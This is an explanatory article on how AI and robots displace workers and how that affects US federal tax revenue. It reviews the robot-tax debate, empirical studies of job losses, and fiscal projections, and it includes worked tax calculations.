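# Displacement of workers by AI and its effect on tax revenue and policy

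## What did Ryan Calo ask about jobs and taxes in 2017?

Workers are displaced when they lose paid work because a machine now does their tasks. They may find another job, at the same pay or lower, or they may not. Governments worried about this long before AI. In 1962 President Kennedy said that keeping full employment while automation replaced men was "the major domestic challenge" of the decade, and he responded with a federal program to retrain them. Abbott and Bogenschneider (2018), two legal scholars at the University of Surrey, point out in *Should Robots Pay Taxes?* that taxation came into the discussion late. The United States and most other developed countries collect the bulk of their revenue by taxing what workers earn and spend, so they may lose revenue when a machine replaces a worker.

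Ryan Calo (2017), a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote *Artificial Intelligence Policy* to introduce newcomers to the field. The essay sorts the main policy questions into five groups. Four cover fairness, the use of force, safety, and privacy, and the fifth combines jobs and taxes under the heading "taxation and displacement of labor". Calo aimed to describe each problem without prejudging the answer, and he called his list idiosyncratic.

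### The passage on taxation and displacement

The last of the five groups takes up about two pages, footnotes included. Calo starts with the common worry that AI will displace jobs by mastering tasks people now do. His example is truck driving, a job that self-driving vehicles could eliminate or at least transform.

Machines have been replacing people since the Industrial Revolution, but Calo reports two reasons AI may be different. Automation may go much faster this time, and it may leave very few sectors untouched. He writes that "many suppose" this, citing Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee's book *The Second Machine Age* (2014), and adds no evidence of his own. He concludes that more kinds of people would feel the effects, and that temporary unemployment benefits and retraining would help them less. He leaves the reasoning unstated, but it is easy to fill in. A temporary benefit is enough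 only if the worker finds another job before the money stops, and retraining helps only if the new occupation won't be automated for some years. A driver who retrains as a dispatcher gains little if software is about to take over dispatching.

Calo then reviews the responses on offer. In a December 2016 report on AI and the economy, the Obama White House recommended investing in AI for its benefits, training Americans for the jobs of the future, and strengthening the social safety net. Some writers expected new jobs to replace old ones, or expected AI to free people for tasks that require judgment and creativity, which AI did badly in 2017. Others were considering a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody whether they work or not. Calo supposes that productivity gains from automation would pay for it, but those gains only become public money if a tax collects them. Still others,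 such as Robert Seamans of New York University's Stern School of Business, asked for better data on automation. Calo says they did so "wisely", which is the closest he comes to endorsing any of the responses.

Calo then turns to taxation. He writes that policymakers will also have to think through what AI does to the "public fisc", meaning the government's purse. Robots do not pay taxes. Calo quotes the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, as saying that "inanimate objects are not required to file income tax returns", though his footnote cites a 1984 notice headed as a reply from the Treasury, the IRS's parent department. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thought robots should pay taxes, while others warned that a tax on automation amounts to a tax on innovation and progress. Calo does not choose between them. He closes by observing that the federal and state governments must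 eventually find a way to "keep the lights on" without, say, most of the income tax they now collect.

Calo gives no figures for the jobs or revenue at stake and recommends no tax, which is reasonable for a roadmap. It is odder that he never mentions payroll taxes, because they are the part of federal revenue most exposed to the loss he describes.

### Where federal revenue comes from

A tax base is the income, spending or property that a government taxes. Two large federal taxes include wages in their base. The individual income tax falls on most of what a person receives in a year, including wages. The payroll tax falls only on wages and funds Social Security, the public pension system, and part of Medicare, the health insurance program for older people. The worker and the employer each usually pay 7.65 percent, so a $50,000 wage brings in $7,650 in payroll tax, in addition to any income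 tax.

In 2024 the individual income tax supplied about half of federal revenue and payroll taxes about 35 percent, for a combined 84 percent. The corporate income tax, which companies pay on their profits, supplied roughly a tenth. Some individual income tax falls on capital income, meaning income from owning things, such as profits, dividends, interest and capital gains. Excluding that portion, the share of federal revenue that depends on people working is closer to three quarters.

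So Calo's example overstates the loss of income tax, since the owners of the machines would still owe tax on their profits, and understates the loss of payroll tax, which has no such second source. How much revenue a government would lose depends on the labor share, which is the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits, and on the effective tax rate on each kind of income, which is the share paid in tax after deductions and exemptions. If a dollar moves from wages to profits, and profits are taxed at a lower effective rate, revenue falls even though national income is unchanged.

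### The robot-tax debate

"Robot tax" is the popular name for any tax on machines that replace workers. The version Calo cites came from a February 2017 interview in which Kevin Delaney, the editor of the news site Quartz, asked Bill Gates about taxing the installation of robots in factories (Delaney 2017, *Bill Gates*). Gates gave the example of a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work and pays income tax and Social Security tax on it. If a robot comes in to do the same work, he said, "you'd think that we'd tax the robot at a similar level."

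Gates didn't want governments to give up the revenue they had collected from taxing factory wages, because they could use it to pay people to look after the elderly, teach smaller classes and help children with special needs, work for which he saw an immense shortage of people. He was also willing to slow adoption "somewhat" while governments found out which transition programs worked, because he expected machines to be able to replace people in warehouse work, driving and room cleaning at roughly the same time, within twenty years. His reasons for delay are close to Calo's, which were speed and breadth.

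The aims conflict, because a tax that keeps robots out of factories raises no revenue from them, though the workers who keep their jobs still pay tax. It is also unclear what "a similar level" would mean, since a robot has no wage. Gates left the method open. A government could tax the robot's purchase price, the wage the firm saves or the extra profit, and the resulting tax bills would be very different.

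The European Parliament had rejected the idea the day before Quartz published the interview, although the proposal was milder than the headlines suggest. Mady Delvaux had drafted *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) for the legal affairs committee, and most of it dealt with liability, safety and ethics. In one clause of the preamble, she warned that robots might take over much human work without replacing the lost jobs, which would put social security systems at risk "if the current basis of taxation is maintained". A tax on the work of robots, or a fee for using and maintaining them, therefore "should be examined" as a way to fund support and retraining. The committee proposed neither a tax rate nor a tax law. Even so, the European Parliament left the clause out of *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the resolution it passed on 16 February.

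Prodhan (2017), reporting for Reuters, gives the vote as 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions. This vote was on the whole resolution, which did not bind the European Commission. The International Federation of Robotics welcomed the result and said a robot tax would have hurt competitiveness and employment. Delvaux complained that her colleagues had "refused to take account of possible negative consequences on the job market."

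The best-known reply to Gates came from Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. In *Robots are wealth creators and taxing them is illogical* (2017), he agreed that the problem was grave but called Gates's solution "profoundly misguided". He asked why robots should be singled out when boarding-pass kiosks, word processors and mobile banking also save labor, and when vaccines destroy jobs in medicine. He doubted that anyone could separate labor-saving innovations from labor-enhancing ones, or that the IRS could administer the distinction if experts drew it. He also argued that because innovators capture only a small part of the benefit of what they make, the case for subsidizing such machines is as good as the case for taxing them.

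Summers's main argument is that a robot tax can reduce total output. If 50 people can build robots that do the work of 100, a high enough tax will stop them, and society will lose the extra output. Society would do better to let them build the robots and then use "suitable taxes and transfers" to protect whoever loses a job. On this view, a robot tax is "protectionism against progress", and in an open world it may send production abroad. Summers preferred education and retraining reforms, targeted wage subsidies, infrastructure spending and perhaps direct public employment.

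The efficiency argument is strong, but it is an incomplete answer to Calo because every item on Summers's list costs money, and he does not say which taxes would be suitable once wages have shrunk. Another proposal from that spring has the same problem. Bruegel (2017), a Brussels think tank, included in its round-up of the debate the idea of cutting payroll taxes to make human workers cheaper to hire. That would remove part of the incentive to automate, but it would also reduce the second-largest source of federal revenue, so the government would need to find the money elsewhere. The round-up suggests a broader sharing of capital income as one source.

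Summers's point about definitions got support from inside the industry. Steve Cousins (2017), who ran Savioke, a company that makes autonomous robots, wrote in *Is a “robot tax” really an “innovation penalty”?* that he "didn't immediately disagree" with Gates and that a robot tax would help offset falling public revenue. But he wanted agreement first on what a robot is. He noted that the classic definition is a combination of technologies that sense, evaluate and act to carry out a task, which surely covers a thermostat. The European Parliament's resolution was too narrow, listing "at least a minor physical support" among the characteristics of a smart robot. A tax based on that definition would miss AI software that does office work.

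Bessen and Cianciolo (2017), in *Bill Gates Is Wrong That Robots and Automation Are Killing Jobs*, disputed the premise instead. James Bessen, an economist at Boston University's School of Law, argues that automation's effect on employment depends on demand. Between 1810 and 1910, machines took over 98 percent of the labor in a yard of cloth, yet the number of textile workers grew because cloth became cheap and people bought ten times as much of it per head. (With labor per yard down to a fiftieth, employment would still have fallen by four fifths in a population of constant size, but the US population grew about thirteenfold.) Once demand for cloth was satisfied, further automation did cut jobs, and cotton textile employment fell from 400,000 to 16,000.

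Bessen thought computers were still in the earlier phase. Cash machines reduced the staff of an average urban bank branch from 20 to 13, which made branches cheaper, so banks opened more of them and the number of tellers rose. He concluded that a robot tax would slow job growth, but his argument holds only while that phase lasts, and in textiles it ended. He agreed with Gates that funds were needed to retrain workers, but didn't propose another source for them. Seamans also opposed the tax, in NYU Stern's *No, Robots Should Not Be Taxed*. He wrote that automation did require governments to rethink fiscal policy, but that a robot tax would be bad policy "based on the data we currently have", a caveat that fits Calo's praise of better data. He argued that the tax would discourage investment and, where robots complement workers, reduce hiring and wage growth.

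Abbott and Bogenschneider argue that the tax system already favors machines, whereas all these critics assume that, without a robot tax, the market chooses sensibly between people and machines. A firm that replaces an employee stops paying the employer's part of the payroll tax. It can often also claim accelerated depreciation, which lets it deduct the machine's cost from taxable profit faster than the machine wears out. Some firms will therefore automate even where a person would do the job more cheaply before tax. If they are right, a tax that only cancels this advantage would not shrink Summers's pie, because it would remove a distortion that already shrinks it. Economists later used formal models to study how big the advantage is and how far a tax should go in correcting it.

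Abbott and Bogenschneider also estimated the tax revenue at stake, which Calo had not done. Forecasts at the time included Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation. Abbott and Bogenschneider took a consultancy's estimate that existing technology could replace work worth $2.7 trillion a year in US wages, and combined it with effective tax rates on workers of 25 to 55 percent, counting all kinds of tax. Multiplying the two gives between $0.7 trillion and $1.5 trillion a year. They call the method very rough, and the result is better read as a ceiling because it treats every job that machines could do as already lost, assumes that no displaced worker finds other work, and leaves out any tax on the profits of the firms that automate.

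Their goal is neutrality, a system in which a firm's tax bill does not depend on whether a person or a machine does the work. They would reach it by some combination of these measures:

- refusing companies the usual deductions for automated workers;
- an "automation tax" modeled on existing unemployment schemes, to which employers contribute;
- tax preferences for human workers, to offset those for machines;
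- a corporate version of the self-employment tax, which people who work for themselves pay in place of payroll tax;
- a higher corporate tax rate.

Only some of these require a definition of a robot. A higher corporate tax rate and a tax break for employing people do not, so Summers's and Cousins's objection is weaker against those two.

Gates has since taken up this issue. Eleanor Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*, reports on an August 2026 essay in which he complains that employers pay payroll tax on a worker but can usually write off a robot immediately. The write-off is the weaker part of his complaint, because firms also deduct wages from taxable profit immediately, so the difference comes from the payroll tax. He now wants to tax both robots and AI tokens, the units of text or data that an AI model processes, so that the tax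 would also cover software that isn't part of a robot. He responds to the objection that such taxes are inefficient by arguing that a society growing rich from innovation can accept a little inefficiency to keep people employed.

In August 2017, South Korea announced what the press called the world's first robot tax. Korean businesses could then subtract 3 to 7 percent of their investment in automation equipment from their corporate tax, depending on their size, and the government planned to lower that rate by up to two percentage points. Firms that bought robots would still get a smaller tax break, and there would be no tax on the robots themselves.

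## How many jobs have robots and AI displaced?

Abbott and Bogenschneider reached their upper bound of $1.5 trillion a year in lost taxes by counting every job that machines could do as already lost. This does not distinguish between the tasks a machine could do, the jobs people lose to machines, and total employment, which can differ widely. In Bessen's example, cash machines took over much of a teller's work, yet the number of tellers rose. Payroll tax revenue depends on total employment and pay, but the best-known number in the debate measures only what machines could do.

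### The 47 percent estimate

In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of automation. They and a group of machine-learning researchers first labeled 70 occupations by hand, choosing only those they felt most confident about. For each one, they read the job description and task list in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database, and asked whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do all of the tasks, given enough data. They labeled the occupation 1 if it could and 0 if it could not.

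To cover the rest, Frey and Osborne chose nine O\*NET ratings for abilities that they expected machines to lack for some time. These ratings cover perception and handling, such as finger dexterity and work in cramped spaces; creativity, such as originality; and social skill, such as negotiation and caring for people. They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples, to predict the label from the nine ratings, and ran it on all 702 occupations for which they had data. It gave each occupation a probability, and they called anything above 0.7 high risk. High-risk occupations employed 47 percent of US workers in 2010. Another 19 percent worked in medium-risk occupations and 33 percent in low-risk ones.

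The researchers tested the classifier by training it on half of the labeled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this a hundred times with different halves. It scored almost 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. But the test measures agreement with the researchers' labels, so if they had misjudged what machines would be able to do, the classifier would have reproduced the mistake and still scored well.

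"We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated," Frey and Osborne wrote. They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation, public resistance and any new jobs. But they also gave readers some reason to mistake the result for a forecast of job losses. They wrote that the high-risk jobs could be automated "perhaps over the next decade or two", suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, and expected truck driving and legal writing to be automated soon.

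Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, kept much of Frey and Osborne's approach but dropped the assumption that machines replace whole occupations. They used an international survey of what individual workers do at work. Frey and Osborne's method gives the same probability of automation to a bookkeeper who enters invoices all day and one who spends half the week talking to clients, while a method based on tasks can separate them. Arntz and colleagues found that even in the occupations Frey and Osborne rated high-risk, workers do some tasks that are hard to automate, often face to face. They estimated that 9 percent of jobs were at high risk of automation, both in the United States and on average across 21 countries, with a range from 6 percent in South Korea to 12 percent in Austria.

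The smaller number is better grounded, but actual losses could exceed it because it counts only jobs that machines could take over almost entirely. A firm with ten bookkeepers might give all the client meetings to four of them and automate the rest of the work. That would eliminate six jobs, even though machines couldn't have taken over any of the ten jobs as they were. Arntz and colleagues also warn against reading their figure as expected job losses, because firms adopt technology slowly, workers switch to other tasks, and new technology creates jobs.

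### What industrial robots did to local employment

Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo of Boston University put several of these adjustments into a single model, which they explained for a wider audience in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). In the model, making anything requires many tasks, and either people or machines do each one. The total that employers pay in wages is national income multiplied by the labor share, and technology changes it in three ways:

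- Displacement: machines take over tasks from people, which lowers the labor share.
- Productivity: production becomes cheaper, so national income grows, and with it the demand for people in the tasks that remain.
- New tasks: technology creates work that people do better than machines, which raises the labor share again.

Suppose automation cuts the labor share from 60 to 57 percent. National income must then grow by 5.3 percent just to keep total wages where they were. A machine that is far cheaper than the worker may bring that much growth. A machine that is barely cheaper displaces the same worker and adds almost nothing to output, so in this model mediocre automation is worse for workers than brilliant automation. (With Andrea Manera, Acemoglu and Restrepo later asked whether the US tax code encourages the mediocre kind.)

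Theory alone can't settle which effect is larger. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017) measured the net effect of industrial robots by comparing US commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work, between 1990 and 2007. They had no count of the robots in each zone, so they inferred its exposure from its industries. If robots spread quickly in car manufacturing, for example, a zone with many car workers counted as highly exposed. They used European data on how quickly each industry adopted robots, because American firms might buy robots for reasons that also affect American jobs, such as a jump in local wages.

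Employment and wages fell in the exposed zones relative to the others. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. Robohub's *How many jobs do robots really replace?* puts the national effect at about 3.3 workers replaced per robot. This matches the 0.2-point drop if roughly six in ten people have jobs, since a thousand workers then correspond to about 1,650 people, and 0.2 percent of 1,650 is 3.3. Brown, in an article for MIT's business school, puts the total at about 400,000 jobs. That is a serious loss for the places concerned, but well under 1 percent of US employment.

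The 2017 draft gave ranges of 0.18 points to roughly twice that for employment and 0.25 to 0.5 percent for wages. The 2020 version, published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, replaced these ranges with the single estimates above, and its employment estimate is near the bottom of the original range.

Before 1990, the zones that robots later affected most had followed the same trends as the rest, which is good evidence that they were not declining anyway. Acemoglu and Restrepo's national estimate is less certain than their local ones because part of it comes from their model. When robots make cars cheaper, buyers everywhere benefit, and comparing zones cannot detect a gain they all share, so they had to add that gain using the model. Their estimates also measure net losses, so they do not count a welder who lost a job to a robot and found another in the same zone.

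### Generative AI and young workers

Generative AI, which produces text, code and images, reached the general public with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The most detailed US evidence on its effects comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study that uses records from the payroll company ADP. Its main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. The study uses ratings from earlier research to rank occupations by how much of their work language models could do, then divides them into five groups.

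The study found no widespread displacement. Employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed group of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The study's headline figure is the gap between these two results. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is at 89 percent of its 2022 level, which is 19 percent below the 110 percent it would have reached if it had grown as fast as in the others. About half of that gap comes from growth in the other occupations, so 19 percent is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs.

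An 11 percent fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the exposed occupations amounts to at most about 0.6 percent of all jobs in the sample. People that age make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 percent of them worked in those occupations in 2022. Employment among workers aged 35 to 49 in the same occupations rose about 10 percent.

The best evidence that AI contributed to the gap comes from data on how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic sorts conversations into those in which the user hands a task over to the model and those in which the user works alongside it. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, but did not show the same decline in occupations where people mostly work alongside the model. The link between handing tasks over and falling employment weakens steadily with workers' age. One possible reason is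 that language models are good at what textbooks and manuals contain, which is most of what a new graduate knows, and worse at what people learn on the job.

Frey and Osborne had expected occupations with lower wages and less education to be at greater risk of automation. By contrast, in the ranking that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use, college graduates make up no more than 35 percent of workers in any occupation in the fifth least exposed to AI.

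*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, at 7,000 workplaces, and linked the answers to administrative records of pay and hours. They then compared workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with those that had not. Their estimates rule out changes larger than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT appeared. The paper's later abstract reports the same result for intensive users and early-career jobs. The March 2026 update, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), also found no effect, even though most employers in exposed occupations had by then adopted chatbots in some organized way. According to a University of Chicago summary of the update, employers gave staff new duties, such as checking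 AI output, while average earnings barely moved.

The two studies may disagree because they compare different things. If AI makes all firms in an industry cautious about hiring beginners, including firms that have not adopted it, a comparison of adopters with non-adopters will show little. The end date of the Danish data can't fully explain the disagreement, because in the ADP records young workers in the most exposed occupations had already fallen 13 points behind those in the least exposed by 2024. It is also possible that AI had no measurable effect in Denmark and that something else is holding back young Americans.

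The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that research cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, though employment of young workers appears to be slowing. It also observes that firms sometimes blame AI for layoffs they make for other reasons, which is a good reason to distrust tallies based on company announcements. Genre and Parpais report on a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms in early 2026, which found that two thirds of firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI. Firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years, but most of that reduction had not yet happened.

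The Statistics Canada study *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, both in occupations exposed to AI and in those that were not. A second Statistics Canada study, from November 2026, found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a cause that affects young people generally. *The Weakest Link*, a report on the youth labor market by the Canadian research center CSLS, attributes the decline partly to the slowing economy.

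### Interest rates, the pandemic and education

The US pattern has several possible causes besides AI. Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, and higher rates make firms hire less. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. A change in tax law may also have contributed. From 2022, US firms could no longer deduct software development costs immediately, which made programmers more expensive to employ.

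Brynjolfsson and colleagues test each of these explanations by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. Before any adjustment, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates leaves the figure almost unchanged. The most rate-sensitive jobs are in fields such as construction, where exposure to AI is low. The pattern also survives when the researchers exclude computer occupations or technology firms, which counts against both the hiring boom and the software deduction as full explanations. However, their measure of sensitivity comes from interest-rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the 2022 increases' effect on office work.

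The pandemic's effect on employment deserves attention beyond technology firms. AI-exposed jobs were easier to do from home, and by mid-2020 young workers' employment in them had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the pandemic gain by late 2022. The remaining 17 points came afterwards, so a return to pre-pandemic levels does not explain them.

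Remote work may have had a more lasting effect. In *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?*, Dobson (2026) reports researchers' argument that working from home weakens the incentive to hire young people. Using online profiles and job postings, Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring weakens considerably once they account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also account for remote work in the payroll data, but still find a relative fall of about 15 points.

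Education is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Occupations exposed to AI employ many graduates, and the pandemic disrupted the schooling of people who are now in their early twenties. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the estimated fall in employment halves to 9 points. When they adjust for education, interest rates and remote work together, it is 8 points, and the margin of error includes zero. They argue that adjusting for education may remove part of AI's real effect, because AI is best at the kind of knowledge that formal education provides. That is plausible, but the data cannot show whether it is true, and the researchers do not claim to have measured AI's causal effect.

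The ADP sample also over-represents large firms and occupations exposed to AI. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers from 2022 to 2024 was only 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 13 points in the ADP sample. Both sources show similar gaps of more than 20 points in professional, information and financial services, but their results differ for education, health and public administration. The evidence for an AI effect is therefore much stronger for white-collar business jobs than for young workers as a whole.

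### Hiring slowdowns and layoffs

A firm can shrink its staff by dismissing people or by not replacing those who leave. In the ADP records, the employment gap between young workers in the most and least exposed occupations came from hiring. Separations, which include both layoffs and resignations, fell after 2022 in the exposed occupations at least as much as in the least exposed ones. The Bank of Canada reports a similar pattern among Canadian workers in highly exposed occupations, whose risk of unemployment has risen since 2019 mainly because those without a job take longer to find one. However, a California study of unemployment insurance claims suggests higher layoff rates among exposed workers with college degrees.

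Most of a hiring slowdown would not show up in unemployment claims or layoff notices. A graduate who has never held a job usually cannot claim unemployment insurance and is not on any list of dismissed staff. Strictly speaking, the graduate has not been displaced, because they had no job to lose. But if they cannot find work elsewhere, the government loses the same payroll tax as it would after a layoff.

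Comparing occupations can also exaggerate the loss. Suppose a graduate who would have become a programmer trains as an electrician instead. Employment falls by one in an exposed occupation and rises by one in a less exposed occupation, so the gap widens by two jobs while total employment stays the same. The comparison can also miss a loss, since there would be no gap if AI reduced hiring equally in every occupation. And if a start-up outside the ADP sample hires a programmer whom an older firm turned down, the records show a lost job even though the job only moved to another employer.

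None of these studies can therefore show how many jobs AI has displaced. Large, economy-wide losses in the US by June 2026 are very unlikely, since total employment in the payroll sample kept growing. To trace smaller losses, Brynjolfsson and colleagues would want frequent records of every worker's age and occupation, but no existing US source provides all of this.

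## What happens to tax revenue when machines replace paid work?

The revenue a government loses when a machine takes over a job depends on how much tax the job brought in and on who receives the money the employer saves. Under the IRS (2025) tax schedule, a single American without children who earns $60,000 in 2026 pays no income tax on the first $16,100, 10 percent on the next $12,400 and 12 percent on the rest, for a total of $5,020. At the rates in the Social Security Administration's *Automatic Determinations*, payroll tax adds $9,180, half of it from the employer. In total, the job brings the federal government $14,200 a year.

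Suppose software takes over the job at almost no cost, the worker finds no other job, and the whole saving becomes profit. The employer saves $64,590 (the wage plus the employer's half of the payroll tax) and owes 21 percent corporate tax on it, or $13,564. The government loses only about $600 overall. But corporate tax goes into the general budget, so Social Security and Medicare lose the full $9,180 of payroll tax unless Congress replaces it.

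The loss is much larger for a worker who earns $200,000:

| | $60,000 worker | $200,000 worker |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax | $5,020 | $36,734 |
| Payroll tax, both halves | $9,180 | $28,678 |
| Total tax from the job | $14,200 | $65,412 |
| Employer's saving | $64,590 | $214,339 |
| Corporate tax on the saving | $13,564 | $45,011 |
| Change in federal revenue | −$636 | −$20,401 |

Income tax rates rise with the wage, while the corporate rate is the same for every dollar of profit. The government takes 22 percent of what the lower-paid job costs the employer and 31 percent of what the higher-paid job costs. This difference matters more for AI than for the factory robots Gates had in mind, because the occupations most exposed to language models employ many graduates, who tend to earn more.

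Taxes on shareholders could close the gap. If the company paid out the rest of its profit as dividends to people in the top bracket, they would owe a further 23.8 percent. The government would then collect about $25,700 in the first case and $85,300 in the second, more than it did from the workers. It rarely collects that much because, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem*, a lot of capital sits in tax-protected retirement accounts and charitable endowments. Other shareholders can put off the tax as long as the company retains the profit and they keep their shares.

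### New jobs, AI suppliers and lower prices

If the $60,000 worker finds a new job at $45,000, the new job brings in $10,105 in income and payroll tax. With the corporate tax on the old employer's saving included, the government is about $9,500 a year better off than before. The $200,000 worker would need a new job paying roughly $78,000 for the government to break even. Both results assume the new job adds to total employment. If the displaced worker takes a job someone else would have had, the government gains nothing from that job.

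The employer may also have to pay its saving to the company that supplies the AI. The tax then depends on the supplier's profit. If the supplier receives the full $64,590 and spends half on equipment that it can deduct immediately, it owes $6,782 that year. The equipment makers and their staff pay tax on what they earn from the sale, but some of them are abroad. Brookings' *Future tax policy* tests the tax system against an extreme hypothetical in which AI systems run AI companies and reinvest most of the surplus, leaving little taxable profit.

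Finally, competition may force the employer to cut its prices by the whole amount it saves. Customers benefit, but the federal government does not tax people for paying less. Windfall Trust's *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* lists lower prices and free services among the gains from AI that escape taxation. But if customers spend what they save on something else, that money becomes wages and profits in another business, and the government taxes those.

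### Three projections for the United States

In *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a report for the research institute RAND, Price and Suresh (2026) combine two of these variations: whether displaced workers find new jobs, and whether suppliers sell AI at a monopoly price or at cost. They apply the resulting four cases to a transition in which AI displaces 10 percent of the workforce, around 17 million people, and to a hypothetical economy in which it displaces every worker. They conclude that federal revenue is highly vulnerable.

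When AI suppliers are monopolists, most of the lost wages become profits, but the corporate tax rate would have to roughly double to match the rates on labor. In the worked example, a corporate rate of 22 percent would be enough for the first worker and 31 percent for the second. Price and Suresh may find a wider gap because the best-paid white-collar jobs provide a disproportionate share of tax revenue and because companies avoid tax by moving intellectual property to foreign subsidiaries. When suppliers sell AI at cost, AI services undercut existing firms, prices fall, and revenue from both corporate and wage taxes falls.

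Even if displaced workers find jobs at similar pay, Price and Suresh expect a shock to the budget equivalent to a recession. The worked example, in which a new job left the government better off, leaves out the time spent looking for work. People pay little tax while they are unemployed, and if millions of them cut their spending at once, other businesses also earn less and pay less tax.

In July 2026, economists John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, projected that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion to federal revenue in 2030, according to the key findings in TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*. An increase of that size would put revenue 3.3 percent above the Congressional Budget Office's baseline forecast. In this scenario, the economy grows by 3.3 percent a year while workers' share of national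 income falls. Axios reports that revenue would barely change with slow AI growth.

The shift toward capital income cuts the revenue gain roughly in half, compared with what it would be if workers and owners kept their 2026 shares of national income. The CBO expects a deficit of $2.2 trillion in 2030, so even the full $216 billion would cover only a tenth of it.

In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) estimate how AI could affect federal debt over thirty years. The CBO expects debt to rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056. In their fourth and most disruptive scenario, AI adds a percentage point a year to productivity growth, which makes the economy about 35 percent larger by the end. Unemployment rises by 2 percentage points, the share of adults in the labor force falls by 4 points, and all the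 extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of households. Debt ends up at about 126 percent of GDP, 49 points lower than the CBO expects. If workers in the richest fifth shared the extra income, debt would be 94 points lower than the CBO expects, which is below today's level.

The difference comes from the tax rate. Households in the richest fifth pay an average of 25.9 percent of their income in federal taxes, and Dynan and her colleagues use that rate when labor shares the gains. For capital income alone they use 15 percent, which they reach in four steps:

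1. Some of AI's profits will come from new investments that earn just enough to be worth funding. The CBO puts the tax rate on these at about 6 percent for equipment and 21 percent for buildings, and Dynan and her colleagues take 10 percent as a rough average.
2. Other profits will come from existing assets or exceed the ordinary return. The company pays 21 percent on these, and shareholders pay about 9 percent of what remains, because they can delay selling and their heirs escape tax on earlier gains. The combined rate is 28 percent.
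3. They assume that half of the income falls into each group, which gives 19 percent.
4. They lower this to 15 percent to allow for tax evasion.

The third step is a guess, and a lot depends on it. If all of AI's profits exceeded the ordinary return, the rate would be 28 percent before evasion, slightly above the 25.9 percent for the richest households. A few very profitable AI companies would therefore reduce tax revenue less than the 15 percent rate implies, provided they report their profits in the United States.

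Debt can also fall without tax revenue rising much relative to GDP. In their first scenario, where productivity grows by an extra half point a year and everyone's income rises in proportion, debt falls by 39 points. Higher revenue relative to GDP accounts for only 2 of those points. Another 30 come from federal spending growing more slowly than the economy, partly because Social Security payments to people who have already retired rise with prices rather than wages. Dynan and her colleagues warn that the improvement may be partly illusory, since Congress has usually kept much of its spending roughly stable relative to GDP.

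### Why RAND finds a loss and the others a gain

The studies make different comparisons. Price and Suresh focus mainly on the revenue lost when AI replaces wages that the government already taxes. Suppose national income is $100. Workers receive $60 and pay 25 percent of it in tax, and owners receive $40 and pay 15 percent, so revenue is $21. If $10 moves from workers to owners, revenue falls to $20.

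If the economy also grows by 10 percent, revenue rises to $22, which is more than the original $21 but less than the $23.10 that the same growth would have brought with unchanged shares. Iselin and Nunn make both comparisons, and Dynan and her colleagues likewise add AI's growth to a forecast. In all three studies, a dollar of capital income brings in less tax than a dollar of wages does. The studies differ on how much extra income AI creates while it displaces workers.

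Dynan and her colleagues also leave out part of the loss. In their fourth scenario, they apply the 15 percent rate only to the additional income and make no adjustment for existing wages that become capital income when workers lose their jobs. They say this effect might be small if the displaced workers are mostly low-paid, because such workers pay little income tax, but those workers also pay payroll tax. Together, the two taxes come to about 19 percent of what the job costs the employer for a single worker on $30,000 with no children, and 22 percent for the worker on $60,000. The omission therefore makes the scenario too optimistic, especially if AI mostly displaces graduates.

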